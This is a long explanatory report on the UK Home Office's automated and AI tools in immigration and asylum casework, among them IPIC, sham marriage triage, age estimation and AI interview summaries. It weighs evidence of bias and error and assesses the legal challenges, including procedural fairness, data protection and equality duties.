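The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies "business rules" to the Home Office's records. A hypothetical rule might find everyone whose last appeal failed three months ago and who holds a valid passport, then suggest that staff consider arranging their return. Managers can narrow the results, and staff accept or reject each suggestion.

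The Home Office gave this account to the information regulator, the ICO, which published it in its *Decision notice* (2024). The department said that IPIC "is not trained", which means that people write its rules and software doesn't learn them from past cases, so many people wouldn't call it AI. ORG's warning that AI picks up prejudice from data therefore doesn't fit IPIC well, though a rule can still discriminate if someone writes nationality into it.

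Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making FOI requests about IPIC. It found training materials that mention suggestions about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office denies using IPIC to decide who gets bail or on what conditions, and says IPIC recommends only which case to work on next. The ICO accepted this. Both accounts could be true if IPIC suggests reviewing someone's bail but not what to decide. The order of cases still matters, because people at the top of the list may face enforcement action first.

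Privacy International worries that staff will accept the suggestions without thinking. Officials must explain why they reject a suggestion but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable suggestions and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Rejecting a suggestion still takes more work, which gives busy officials a reason to avoid it.

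The best evidence of possible errors concerns the records that the rules use. Privacy International says that the Home Office has listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. If a record wrongly shows that somebody has no right to stay, even a sensible rule could lead to a recommendation for enforcement action against them. The Home Office says it checks a random sample from its rules and data every year, but it gave the requester no results.

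In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO that two tools, IPIC and one for reviewing electronic monitoring, break privacy law. Computer Weekly reported that its legal submission was 94 pages long.

### Does the sham marriage tool discriminate?

A sham marriage is one that a couple enters to get around immigration law. Couples have to give notice before marrying in the UK, and registrars refer some of them to the Home Office if a partner's immigration status raises questions. *Written evidence (NTL0046)*, which the charity Public Law Project submitted to Parliament in 2021, describes what happens next. Software gives each couple a green or red light, and red means officials should investigate. They may interview the couple and visit their home. A couple who refuse to cooperate can't marry. If officials decide the marriage is a sham, the couple can still marry, but one or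 both may lose their immigration status and face removal.

The Home Office has used a version built with machine learning since April 2019. Its developers trained it on three years of marriage referrals, and it applies the patterns it found to new couples. The book chapter *The Home Office Laboratory* counts eight risk factors. The Home Office has disclosed only some of them, including the couple's age difference and the number of trips they have taken together.

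This method can repeat old prejudices. Suppose officials used to investigate Albanian couples more often than others. They would have found more sham marriages among Albanians even if such marriages were equally common in every group. A system trained on those results would rate new Albanian couples as riskier. Removing nationality from the data wouldn't necessarily help, because other facts can correlate with it. For example, people whose nationality means they need visas for most countries may take fewer trips with their partners.

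A graph in the Home Office's equality assessment showed that Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian couples got red lights 20 to 25 per cent of the time, more often than couples of any other nationality. This is the best public evidence of unequal treatment by any system in ORG's second report. But it describes the tool as it was by 2021, and it doesn't prove that the red lights were wrong. To find out whether they were, the department would have to investigate some green-light couples as well and compare how many sham marriages it found in each group.

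openDemocracy obtained records showing that officials investigated 15,000 couples and found 1,319 sham marriages, or about 9 per cent. Some of these cases predate the 2019 tool, so the 9 per cent figure isn't the tool's success rate. Each investigation delayed the couple's wedding by up to ten weeks, though most did not find a sham marriage.

The Public Law Project asked for the remaining risk factors, and the Home Office refused. The charity appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes over information requests. A panel heard the appeal in January 2023 and dismissed it in February. But the panel also accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination", according to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. Indirect discrimination means that a rule applied to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. It is lawful if the public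 body can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The panel was deciding an information dispute, so its remark doesn't make the tool unlawful.

A Home Office spokesperson had earlier said that the triage system "is not indirectly biased", according to a news article reposted by the AI Incident Database. The tribunal's remark and the department's own graph make that hard to accept. The Home Office could better defend the system by arguing that the difference was justified, but the Public Law Project said in 2023 that it could find no published justification.

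### The visa tool that the Home Office withdrew

The Home Office used to sort visa applications with a "streaming tool" that gave each a red, amber or green rating, based partly on nationality. It scrapped the tool before a judicial review. Officials had spent more time on red applications, and had to justify approving one to a senior colleague. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

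That gap could mean that the tool was good at spotting weak applications, but the rating itself also made refusal more likely, because approving a red application took more work. If the department then used refusals as evidence of which nationalities were risky, the tool's earlier ratings would have influenced that evidence. The Home Office admitted that the tool used nationality as a factor. It withdrew the tool in 2020 after two campaign groups brought a legal challenge, so no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

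### Can software tell how old an asylum seeker is?

Some asylum seekers have no documents to prove their age. Officials have to decide whether they are under 18, because children get extra protection and shouldn't have to share accommodation with unrelated adults. Facial age estimation software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, then estimates a person's age from a new photograph. Chiusi lists age estimation among the systems the Home Office is trialling or already using.

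Small errors in age estimates matter a lot near 18. Suppose the software is wrong by two and a half years on average, is as likely to overestimate as underestimate, and has errors that follow a bell curve. It would then put more than a third of people who have just turned 17 at 18 or over. The Home Office could set a higher threshold for treating somebody as an adult, such as an estimated age of 23. This would protect more children, but officials would have to assess many adults in some other way.

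ORG calls the systems in its report "renowned for bias", but its summary gives no error rate for age estimation. A useful test would include people from asylum seekers' home countries and people who have spent months travelling in harsh conditions, which can make a face look older. It would also compare the software with officials, who misjudge ages by eye too. If the software is wrong less often, it could protect children whom officials would have treated as adults.

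### What happens when officials search a phone?

The Home Office is using or testing AI to find evidence of immigration offences on the phones of people who entered the country irregularly. A phone may hold thousands of messages and photographs, far more than an investigator could read quickly. ORG's summary doesn't say how the software works or how accurate it is. The software may only look for certain names, places or images, but if it translates or summarises messages, it may well use a language model.

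The context of a message can easily get lost. A man who writes "I have space for three more" might be organising a boat or offering friends a lift. The software could usefully flag this, but an investigator would need to read the whole conversation before treating the message as evidence.

### Facial recognition at the port of Holyhead

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs on a watchlist. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and raises an alert if they are close enough to those of someone on the watchlist. The Home Office has tried this at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Ireland, to find people with deportation orders.

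Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, because very few passengers will be on the watchlist. In a hypothetical case where 5,000 people pass the camera and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, officers would get five false alerts. If the software also correctly matched one passenger with a deportation order, five of the six alerts would still be wrong. This is why the department should publish both the number of alerts at Holyhead and how many were correct.

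In *Bridges*, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the High Court saw evidence that the technology can be less accurate for women and people from ethnic minorities when too few of them appear in the photographs used to train it. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had not met its equality duty because it hadn't done all it reasonably could to check for bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. The Home Office has the same duty to check, but results from one force's software can't show how accurate the system at Holyhead was.

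### Drones, satellites and Cerberus

The government also uses AI with drones, satellites and surveillance towers to watch for small boats. Some of the towers come from Anduril, an American defence company. Software can scan the images continuously and alert a person when it detects something that could be a boat, so staff don't have to watch the images for hours.

Depending on what the person does next, an early sighting could bring a rescue boat to people in danger or help officials stop a crossing. Chiusi asks how the public can tell whether the towers save lives or end them when the government keeps the results secret. Answering that would require knowing how many boats in distress the towers detected, how many they missed and how quickly help arrived.

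Cerberus is the hardest system to assess. The Home Office presents it as a way to identify unknown threats at the border, while ORG fears it could automate racial profiling. Chiusi writes that outsiders can't even find out whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning. This lack of information is a good reason to ask questions about Cerberus, but it isn't evidence that the system discriminates.

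### Does national security justify the secrecy?

Under section 24 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body can withhold information if necessary to safeguard national security. It must still disclose the information if the public interest in doing so is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. A minister can sign a certificate as conclusive proof that the exemption is needed. Section 23 covers information from or about the security services, and requires no public interest test. Bodies can use either section to withhold a whole document or black out parts of it.

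ORG says officials "routinely" cite national security to block requests about AI at the border. It also says that in at least one case the authorities pressured a researcher to withdraw published findings, but its summary doesn't identify the researcher or the authority.

In the two best-documented refusals, the Home Office withheld details of IPIC because releasing them could harm immigration controls, and withheld the sham marriage criteria to protect immigration controls and prevent crime. These exemptions can lead to the same redactions as a national security exemption, but neither case is an example of a national security refusal. ORG's claim is more plausible for border surveillance and Cerberus.

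The argument for some secrecy is strong. If smugglers knew where a tower's view ended, they could send boats around it. A gang arranging sham marriages could tell couples to take a few trips together if it knew that shared travel lowered their risk score. The ICO accepted that even a list of the risk factors without their weights could help people evade the checks.

Privacy International objects that knowing what kinds of recommendations a system makes isn't enough to manipulate it. That is true of very general information, such as whether IPIC covers bail, but the ICO had read the withheld passages and decided that they would probably help people avoid enforcement.

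The case for secrecy is much weaker for error rates. It would be hard for anyone to avoid detection by knowing the share of false alerts at Holyhead, or how often the Home Office's age estimates were wrong by more than two years. The Home Office could publish these figures, along with who checks the systems and how often. ORG's case would be stronger if it focused on this information instead of complaining about secrecy in general.

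### What does ORG want the government to do?

Chiusi recommends banning "undemocratic uses such as mass live surveillance of public spaces", strictly regulating high-risk systems before anyone uses them, and creating a robust public register of government AI tools. Chiusi also wants stronger FOI laws with a narrower definition of national security. The other recommendations are to stop treating AI as a solution to migration, reduce dependence on large foreign technology companies, and challenge anti-immigration politics as well as the technology.

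It isn't clear whether the proposed ban would cover Holyhead. The camera there scans everyone who passes, but the port is a border crossing, where travellers expect some checks. A law would need to specify whether the ban applies there.

Equality law helped to end the visa streaming tool, and data protection law applies to IPIC, so ORG goes too far when it says "There is no regulation". But the UK has no law that requires a department to get approval before it uses a high-risk AI system. Under existing law, outsiders usually have to discover a system, obtain documents about it and then bring a challenge, which can take years.

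A better register would help with the first step, since the asylum tools aren't on the government's existing one. The Public Law Project set up its own in February 2023, listing more than 40 automated systems from across government. The charity says it doesn't oppose automation in principle, unlike ORG in its campaign on immigration decisions. It wants an explanation of how each system works, and even a version of the software that outsiders can run. That would be a good way to test an age estimator for bias, but a working copy of the sham marriage tool would let couples adjust their answers until they got a green light.

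### Is a person always in charge?

The Home Office defends both IPIC and the asylum tools by saying that AI doesn't replace human decision-makers. It told the ICO that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation before making a decision that affects a migrant.

This defence is less convincing for sham marriages. The Public Law Project said the available documents suggested that nobody manually reviewed every red light before an investigation began. A person would still decide whether the marriage was a sham, but the software might have determined who was investigated.

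Human review also covers only what the software flags. Officials never examine a sham marriage that got a green light, and they get no alert for a boat the software missed. Checking only flagged cases can reveal false alarms, but not what the software missed.

### Which findings about the asylum tools apply here?

Applicants don't know when caseworkers use the asylum tools, and Privacy International and the Public Law Project say the Home Office also didn't tell the people affected by IPIC and the sham marriage triage. Concerns about over-reliance also apply to IPIC, because its design makes accepting a suggestion easier than rejecting it.

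The failure rate for interview summaries doesn't measure how well other software recognises a face. An age estimator can be badly wrong, but its errors differ from those of a summarising tool, which can leave a beating out of an interview or invent a release without charge.

The sham marriage tool gave some nationalities more red lights even though its designers were trying to reduce discrimination. That doesn't show that the summary tool produces worse summaries for those nationalities, but the Home Office should test whether it does and publish the results.

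Phone searches could have the most in common with the asylum tools. If the software summarises messages with a language model, the summary could contain a wrong date or a sentence that nobody wrote, so an investigator would need to check it against the original conversation.

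## Is it lawful to use the tools without telling applicants?

Nobody has reported a court ruling on either of the Home Office's asylum tools, so the law is unsettled. The most detailed analysis is a legal opinion that the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote for Open Rights Group and signed on 22 February 2026. They conclude that failing to tell asylum seekers about the tools is "likely to be unlawful". They describe most of the other legal problems as risks that depend on how caseworkers use the tools and what safeguards exist.

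The barristers' opinion is legal advice rather than a ruling. They based it on public documents, and no lawyer for the Home Office had a chance to answer it. They finished it two months before the summary tool went live. The Home Office has since released failure rates that support their argument, but ministers have given assurances that weaken it.

### How firm are the conclusions?

| Ground | What would break the law | The barristers' wording |
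|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | Applicants don't know about the AI and can't see its summaries | "likely to be unlawful" |
| Data protection | A summary is inaccurate, or the applicant gets no explanation or access | "there will be a breach" |
| Duty to inquire | The Home Office hasn't properly assessed accuracy, decision quality, bias and alternatives | "at significant risk of breaching" it |
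| Incomplete evidence | Caseworkers rely on summaries instead of the full evidence | "a significant risk" |
| Mistake of fact | A decision rests on a false statement in a summary | "a significant risk" |
| Human rights | The Home Office does too little to stop errors affecting decisions | "unlikely to have the necessary rigour" |
| Equality duty | The Home Office didn't properly consider the effect on protected groups | "cannot be satisfied" that it complied |

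The conclusion on data protection is the most firmly worded, but it depends on conditions that the barristers could not fully check. On equality, they say only that they can't tell whether the Home Office complied with the law.

Open Rights Group was less careful than the barristers. In its March press release, the campaign group said that the Home Office's use of AI "does not meet a number of legal obligations", while the barristers' summary refers to "various legal risks if the tools remain in their current form".

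### Can an applicant answer a summary she doesn't know about?

Judges have long required public bodies to follow a fair procedure. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the home secretary had to tell life prisoners the gist of the judges' advice on how long they should serve. People usually can't argue their case well without knowing what may count against them. How much a public body must disclose depends on what is at stake, which in an asylum claim can be the applicant's life.

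The barristers argue that asylum seekers therefore have a right to know that AI is used in handling their claims and how, and to receive the text it generates. They consider this argument strongest for the interview summary, because the applicant is well placed to correct it. If the woman with the leaflets saw the sentence "police arrested her in May", she could correct it in one email.

No court has yet recognised such a right, so the barristers compare the summaries with information that public bodies withheld in other cases. One of those cases, *Eisai* (2008), involved a computer model. NICE, which advises the health service on which medicines are worth paying for, had used the model to judge an Alzheimer's drug. It gave the manufacturer a version it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy, because the company couldn't otherwise test the model's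 results.

The comparison only partly helps the applicant. NICE's model produced figures that were central to its advice, and the company had no other way to check them. An asylum seeker, by contrast, already has the transcript that the AI summarises, and the Home Office says the caseworker also reads the transcript.

The department gave the same reason in an FOI response that the barristers quote. It said it would not tell applicants about the summary tool because the tool is an additional aid and the decision-maker still has to review the full transcript. On this view, fairness entitles the applicant to the evidence and the reasons, and she gets both. If a colleague had written the caseworker a one-page outline of the interview, few lawyers would expect the department to send it to the applicant for correction.

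This is a good answer as long as the summary adds nothing to the evidence. But if the caseworker takes the May date from the summary, the department is using against the applicant a date that neither she nor any witness gave. That would be hard to call fair unless the department asked her about it first.

A court could deal with this by requiring caseworkers to put any adverse point to the applicant before relying on it, instead of giving everyone a right to see their summary. Under Home Office policy, interviewers should already do something similar with contradictions. But a caseworker who doesn't realise the date is wrong may not think there is anything to ask.

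The argument for at least telling people that the tools exist is stronger. In *Justice for Health* (2016), the High Court described transparency as an established principle of the common law, which can require a public body to publish the policy it applies. Adding a sentence about AI to the letter inviting applicants to interview would take almost no effort and wouldn't reveal the prompt, which the department has refused to publish because of concerns about cyber security and abuse. In explaining why it doesn't tell applicants, the Home Office gives a reason why notice may be unnecessary but doesn't identify any harm that notice would do.

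### What if the caseworker overlooks evidence or gets a fact wrong?

A caseworker must consider everything material to an asylum claim. The Court of Appeal said so in *Karanakaran* (2000), and the Immigration Rules also require it. Judges examine asylum decisions more strictly than most, and expect the reasons to show that the caseworker weighed every factor that favoured the applicant. The barristers add that the caseworker must consider each fact personally, and that having an AI tool process it isn't enough.

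So if the AI summary leaves out the beating and the caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript, the decision is open to challenge. But the barristers accept that if the caseworker properly considers all the source material, "no issue would arise" from using a summary as an aid. Their argument on this ground therefore depends on what caseworkers do in practice.

The barristers wrote that they could see no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to read everything. Their opinion weakens that claim by quoting an FOI response that refers to a requirement to review the full transcript, and Norris confirmed the requirement in April. But the barristers also want software that makes caseworkers open the source documents, and a record showing that they did. The Home Office has not described either in enough detail to show that caseworkers read the whole transcript.

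They also suspect that caseworkers aren't reading everything, because the tools would save no time if they were. But based on the timings from the trial, caseworkers could read everything and still save time.

Mistakes of fact have their own test, which the Court of Appeal set out in an asylum case, *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). The applicant must show four things:

- The decision-maker was mistaken about an existing fact, which can include what evidence was available.
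- The true position is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
- Neither the applicant nor her advisers caused the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though it need not have been decisive.

The May date fits the test well, because anyone can check that the transcript says "March". A refusal letter stating that the applicant never mentioned ill-treatment would fit too. The omitted uncertainty about who visited her parents' house is a harder case. Her mother thought the visitors were police, and lawyers could argue about whether "police officers" is a mistake or a fair reading of the applicant's evidence.

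The barristers cite figures from the trial to show that mistakes are likely. The live sampling now gives them better evidence for the summary tool, but it measures the share of bad summaries, not the share of decisions they affected.

Neither of these grounds requires new law about AI. A decision that rests on the wrong date is just as open to challenge if a caseworker misread the transcript. The grounds are mainly useful for challenging individual refusals, which a court could overturn without ruling on whether the department should use the tools.

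### Did the Home Office find out enough before using the tools?

Public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case about schools. The barristers argue that the duty is especially strong here, and that the Home Office needed to measure the tools' errors, their effect on the quality of decisions and their potential for bias. They say it also had to consider alternatives and keep monitoring the tools after launch.

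The Open Rights Group report suggests some alternatives to the AI tools. Software could label a transcript instead of summarising it, so that the caseworker can find every passage about torture. The Home Office could also make its country notes easier to read, or recruit and train more caseworkers. There is no public sign that it compared these options with the AI tools.

The Home Office can point to its 2024 trials, as Norris did in Parliament in April. The courts also leave public bodies a lot of room to decide how much to investigate. In *Balajigari* (2019), which the barristers cite, the Court of Appeal said judges should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A department can meet that standard without choosing the best test or tool.

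The Home Office is in a better position on the summary tool than on policy search, because it measured faulty summaries in the trial and again in live use. But it must take those results into account. Carrying on as before after the live results would need a rational explanation, and the department has not published one. If it has no internal error rate for policy search, its inquiries into that tool look thin even by the courts' generous standard.

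### Does the summary tool break data protection law?

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to the interview summary because the summary is information about an identifiable person. Most asylum interviews also contain details such as a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, which the law calls special category data and gives extra protection.

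On this ground, applicants don't have to prove that the summary changed the decision, because the law protects the data itself. Even a person whose asylum claim succeeded could complain about a false summary of their interview. The barristers rely on three sets of obligations.

**Accuracy.** Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, having regard to the purpose for which they use it. The barristers say that inaccurate summaries will breach the law, but because the duty refers to reasonable steps, an inaccurate summary may not always be a breach. The Home Office could argue that the correct record stays on file and the summary is only a guide to it, but the summary's purpose is to inform the person deciding the claim, so accuracy matters a great deal. The department also knows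 from its own sampling that many summaries fail. Unless it corrected or withdrew those, it would struggle to show that it took every reasonable step.

The barristers argue that the department must tell applicants that it will use the tool. They cite Article 13, which requires an organisation to explain the purposes for which it uses someone's data but doesn't expressly require it to name each piece of software. A general notice that the Home Office uses personal information to decide asylum claims might be enough. Applicants have a stronger argument under Article 5, which imposes a broader duty to process data transparently. Few people would expect a language model to rewrite their account of torture, and the department admits that it doesn't specifically tell applicants it uses one.

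People have a right to see their personal data and to have mistakes corrected. If the Home Office keeps the summary, an applicant can ask for it. The barristers say that refusing her access, and so preventing her from correcting errors, would breach these rights. There is no public example of such a refusal, but an applicant who has never heard of the tool has little reason to ask.

### Does the immigration exemption apply?

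The Data Protection Act 2018 has an immigration exemption that lets the Home Office set aside some data rights, including access and the right to an explanation. It applies where respecting those rights would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control, or the investigation or detection of activities that undermine it. ORG and the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, challenged an earlier version of the exemption in the Court of Appeal in 2021, and the government had to amend it.

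The barristers "cannot presently foresee" how the exemption could cover the AI summaries. They are probably right about most cases, because the applicant already has the transcript and should learn little from a summary that she could use to mislead officials. The exemption doesn't remove the right to correct inaccurate data. Since 2024 the department has also had to decide case by case whether to rely on the exemption, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of telling no applicants.

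The best argument for using the exemption would be that a summary reveals what the caseworker is looking for. If the prompt is to list inconsistencies, an applicant who saw the result could prepare an explanation for each one. But caseworkers are supposed to ask applicants about inconsistencies anyway. The Home Office gave a different reason for not telling applicants in its FOI response, and did not mention immigration control.

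### Do the rules on automated decisions apply?

Data protection law has separate rules for important decisions that a computer makes alone. Parliament relaxed them in section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026 brought that section into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive. The new rules therefore cover all live use of the summary tool, while the old ones still govern decisions caseworkers made with policy search in 2025.

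The new law generally permits automated decisions of this kind if certain safeguards exist, whereas the old law generally banned them, with a few exceptions. Public Law Project objected to this change in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, but noted that tighter restrictions would remain for special category data. Those restrictions would cover most asylum claims, so the Act still limits the Home Office's ability to let software decide them.

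They apply only if a decision is based solely on automated processing, which the Act defines as having "no meaningful human involvement". The information regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what meaningful involvement requires. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when they can still affect it;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
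- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The person should do this for every decision, and spot checks aren't enough. The guidance was still a draft when its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

Ordinary use of the asylum tools doesn't look like a solely automated decision. A caseworker weighs the evidence, chooses the outcome and writes the reasons, and the AI summary doesn't recommend an outcome. A caseworker who read only the summary would fail to take account of the relevant data, but a person would still be making the decision. The barristers make no claim under the rules on solely automated decisions, and they see no sign so far that caseworkers have let the tools decide for them.

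If the rules did apply, the applicant would have the right to receive information about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the range of decisions the rules cover could change.

The Home Office's usual defence, that humans make the decisions, therefore works well against this part of the law but doesn't settle the rest. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by LOTI (London's public sector innovation body) and the law firm Shoosmiths, likewise notes that many decisions outside the special rules still carry duties of transparency and human review.

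### Has the Home Office met its equality duty?

The Public Sector Equality Duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, governs how public bodies reach a decision rather than the outcome. To comply, the Home Office had to understand how the tools might affect different groups and make inquiries if it didn't know.

The barristers would need to see the Home Office's unpublished equality assessments to say whether it did so. The department says it completed them before the pilots, and the law doesn't require it to publish them.

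The timing of the equality assessment is more awkward. One written before the pilots could not have covered their results, and the department promised to publish an updated one only after the launch. In *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal said the equality duty reassures people that officials considered their interests before policies are "formulated or brought into effect". If nobody at the Home Office reconsidered the equality risks between the trial and the launch, a later assessment could not easily make up for that.

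The department may have done this work without publishing it, and a single internal document could settle the issue. The barristers cite a 2025 case in which an inadequate assessment led to a breach, so the document's quality would matter as well as its date.

Equality law also has broad exceptions for immigration, which let governments treat some nationalities differently and make it harder to win a claim simply by showing unequal outcomes. The exceptions would be an odd defence if the tool wrote worse summaries for Eritreans than for Iranians, because no minister has announced a policy of treating them differently in this way.

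### Could the tools breach human rights or refugee law?

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The ban is absolute, so saving time or money cannot justify breaching it. A state must not send someone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment, and must assess that risk independently and rigorously before removing anyone. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes these obligations enforceable in British courts. The Refugee Convention also forbids returning refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger, but lets each country design its own procedure for deciding claims.

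The barristers say that a system that let AI determine asylum claims could not meet this standard, but they don't rule out all use of AI. They see a danger that caseworkers may act on false information or overlook facts, without safeguards strong enough to prevent harm. They count "a robust appeals process" among those safeguards, so the Home Office's best answer is that a refused applicant can usually ask a judge to reassess the risk before she is removed.

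That makes Article 3 a difficult basis for attacking the tools in general. Someone would have to show that the tools create a significant risk of people being sent back to ill-treatment. For that to happen, a summary would have to be wrong, the caseworker would have to rely on it, and the appeal would have to fail to correct the error. This could happen, but nobody has measured how often it does. The argument is more promising for someone whose claim the Home Office has certified as "clearly unfounded", because she has no appeal.

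### Is breaking the AI Playbook unlawful?

Breaching the AI Playbook isn't automatically unlawful, but courts sometimes hold departments to their own published policies. In *Mandalia* (2015), the Supreme Court held that applicants are entitled to have their cases decided under the relevant policy unless there is a good reason to depart from it. The barristers thought it "unlikely" that this rule applies to the Playbook as a whole, but they would expect a more specific Home Office policy on AI in asylum decisions to bind the department in this way.

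That gives the department an unfortunate incentive not to publish detailed rules for using the tools, because applicants could hold it to them. Without such rules, applicants have only general principles to rely on.

The Playbook can still affect a case indirectly. Fairness and reasonableness depend on context, and the barristers think judges will consider the government's own standards. A department that told the public nothing would find it harder to defend its silence as reasonable when central guidance calls for openness. The barristers described the failure to inform asylum seekers as "likely to be unlawful". Open Rights Group's October web page wrongly says they reached that finding about the failure to follow the Playbook itself.

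### Do the existing safeguards deal with an omission?

Norris told Parliament in November 2025 that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The barristers agree that the tools cannot lawfully do this, but seriously doubt that they don't do it in practice. The Home Office still has a substantial case, because asylum applicants have more protections than most people who complain about an official's working notes. An applicant can correct the transcript, which is the official record of her evidence, and a trained caseworker must read all of it before deciding. If her claim is refused, she gets written reasons, and on appeal a judge can usually hear her evidence afresh and reach a different conclusion.

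These safeguards should deal reasonably well with the wrong date. The refusal letter would probably mention May, and the applicant could show the judge that the transcript has March.

They work less well if the summary, which she never sees, leaves out the beating. The transcript includes her answer about the belt, so she has nothing to correct in it. A caseworker who reads the summary first might take the claim to be about a short detention without serious harm, and then give little thought to that answer when they read the transcript. The refusal letter might then say that the police held her briefly and have no continuing interest in her, and both statements could be accurate.

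An alert lawyer would notice that the letter ignores the beating and raise it on appeal, without needing to know why the caseworker overlooked it. The judge could then give the beating proper weight and correct the result, but the applicant may have to wait more than a year for that.

Policy search can cause an omission that is harder to repair. In the trial, some caseworkers used it to prepare for interviews. If its answer leaves out the advice that people who have been detained before may be at risk, the interviewer may not ask much about what happened in custody. The transcript would then lack that evidence, and a caseworker who read every word would not find it. The applicant could still tell a judge about it later, but the Home Office might ask why she hadn't mentioned it before.

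### Which arguments would be strongest in court?

The best argument is probably that the common law and the general data protection duty of transparency require the Home Office to tell applicants about the summary tool. The Home Office has admitted that it doesn't specifically tell them, which is the most important fact. Its strongest defence would be the wording of its general privacy notice, together with evidence that caseworkers read the transcript first or in full. The claim that every applicant must automatically receive the summary goes further and is less certain to succeed.

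The accuracy argument is also strong, because the department's own specialists found the faults, but it depends on what staff did with the failed summaries, which the Home Office hasn't disclosed. The equality argument could become the strongest or fail once a court sees the assessments. The argument based on the duty to inquire is more promising against policy search than against the summary tool, unless the department has unpublished test results.

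An applicant can challenge her refusal on conventional grounds if there was a mistake or omission, but she needs evidence that it affected the decision. The general human rights challenge looks hardest to win as long as most people can appeal.

A successful legal challenge over the failure to tell applicants would not necessarily stop the Home Office from using AI. The department might only have to add a paragraph to its letters and give applicants their summaries when they ask. That is much less than the ban ORG wants, but it would let applicants find errors that nobody outside the department can see now.

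The barristers expected judges to consider these issues "in due course". The Upper Tribunal's ruling on the Moroccan woman's claim did not settle them, because nobody has traced the missing note to either tool.

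## What can applicants, inspectors and regulators do about errors?

If the Home Office refuses an asylum claim because of a faulty AI summary, the applicant can usually ask a judge to correct the mistake. She is much less likely to find out that AI caused it, because the department doesn't tell her that it used AI tools. The chief inspector and the information regulator could look for problems across many cases, and by October 2026 both had started asking about the tools.

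### Where can a refused applicant start?

Suppose the Home Office refuses the imaginary applicant's claim in December 2026. Her refusal letter gives May as the date of her arrest and treats the mismatch with her written statement as a reason to doubt her. Her copy of the transcript has March. These are her main options if she is in the UK:

| Route | What it can put right | Usual time limit | Main obstacle |
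|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the caseworker used AI | Nothing directly, but it may confirm her suspicion | None | The department gives claimants no details of its tools |
| Request her personal data | She may get the summary | The department has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex | She has to know that a summary might exist |
| Ask for a correction | The wrong date on her file | The same | It doesn't change the refusal |
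| Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal | The refusal | 14 days after the Home Office sends its decision | The judge may never see the summary |
| Appeal to the Upper Tribunal | A legal error by the first judge | 14 days to ask for permission | She can't simply reargue the facts |
| Judicial review | An unlawful decision or policy | Promptly, and within three months | Judges usually expect her to appeal instead |

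Applicants can write to the Home Office at no charge to ask whether the caseworker used AI, but the department may decline to answer. The date of the asylum refusal can also help them work this out, because caseworkers outside the trial had no AI summaries before 27 April 2026.

A request for personal data is harder to dismiss. The applicant should ask specifically for any AI-generated summary of her interview and any score a specialist gave it. The Home Office would need an exemption to refuse her request, so Illingworth overstates the law in writing that applicants are "not allowed to see" the summary, although they are not shown it by default. A more practical problem is that it is unclear how long the department keeps the summaries.

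This request may reveal little about the policy search tool. An answer about how police treat people with leaflets is information about a country, so it probably isn't her personal data even if it helped to defeat her claim.

If the summary has a wrong date, an applicant can ask the Home Office to correct it. The correction won't reverse a refusal, but it could matter later. Even successful applicants could have a reason to check their summaries, because most now get only 30 months' permission to stay, and a caseworker considering an extension might read the old summary.

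The appeal deadline comes before these replies, so she would have to lodge the appeal within 14 days and add the summary to her evidence when it arrived.

### Why can an appeal fix the decision but not the cause?

A First-tier Tribunal judge makes a new decision on the evidence, including any that has emerged since the refusal. The applicant can show the judge the transcript, explain that she said March and describe the beating in person, even if she doesn't know where the mistake came from.

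The judge has little reason to find out where "May" came from. Since the Immigration Act 2014, a person appealing an asylum refusal has had to argue that removing her would breach the UK's refugee or human rights obligations. She can't win just by showing that the caseworker followed an unfair procedure. Once the judge accepts that police arrested her in March and beat her, the origin of "May" no longer affects the result.

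The summary may not reach the tribunal. The Home Office has to provide the interview record and any unpublished document it relies on or mentions in the refusal letter. It can argue that the caseworker relied on the transcript and used the summary only as a guide. The judge can order it to produce more documents, but somebody would have to ask for them. A wrong date also gives the judge less of a clue than the missing note did in the Moroccan woman's case.

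If the applicant wins her appeal, the Home Office learns that a judge believed her, but not that its tool changed a date, so the error won't appear in the tool's failure rate unless somebody traces it. There is even less evidence of errors when applicants lose or never appeal.

### Why do people without lawyers gain least?

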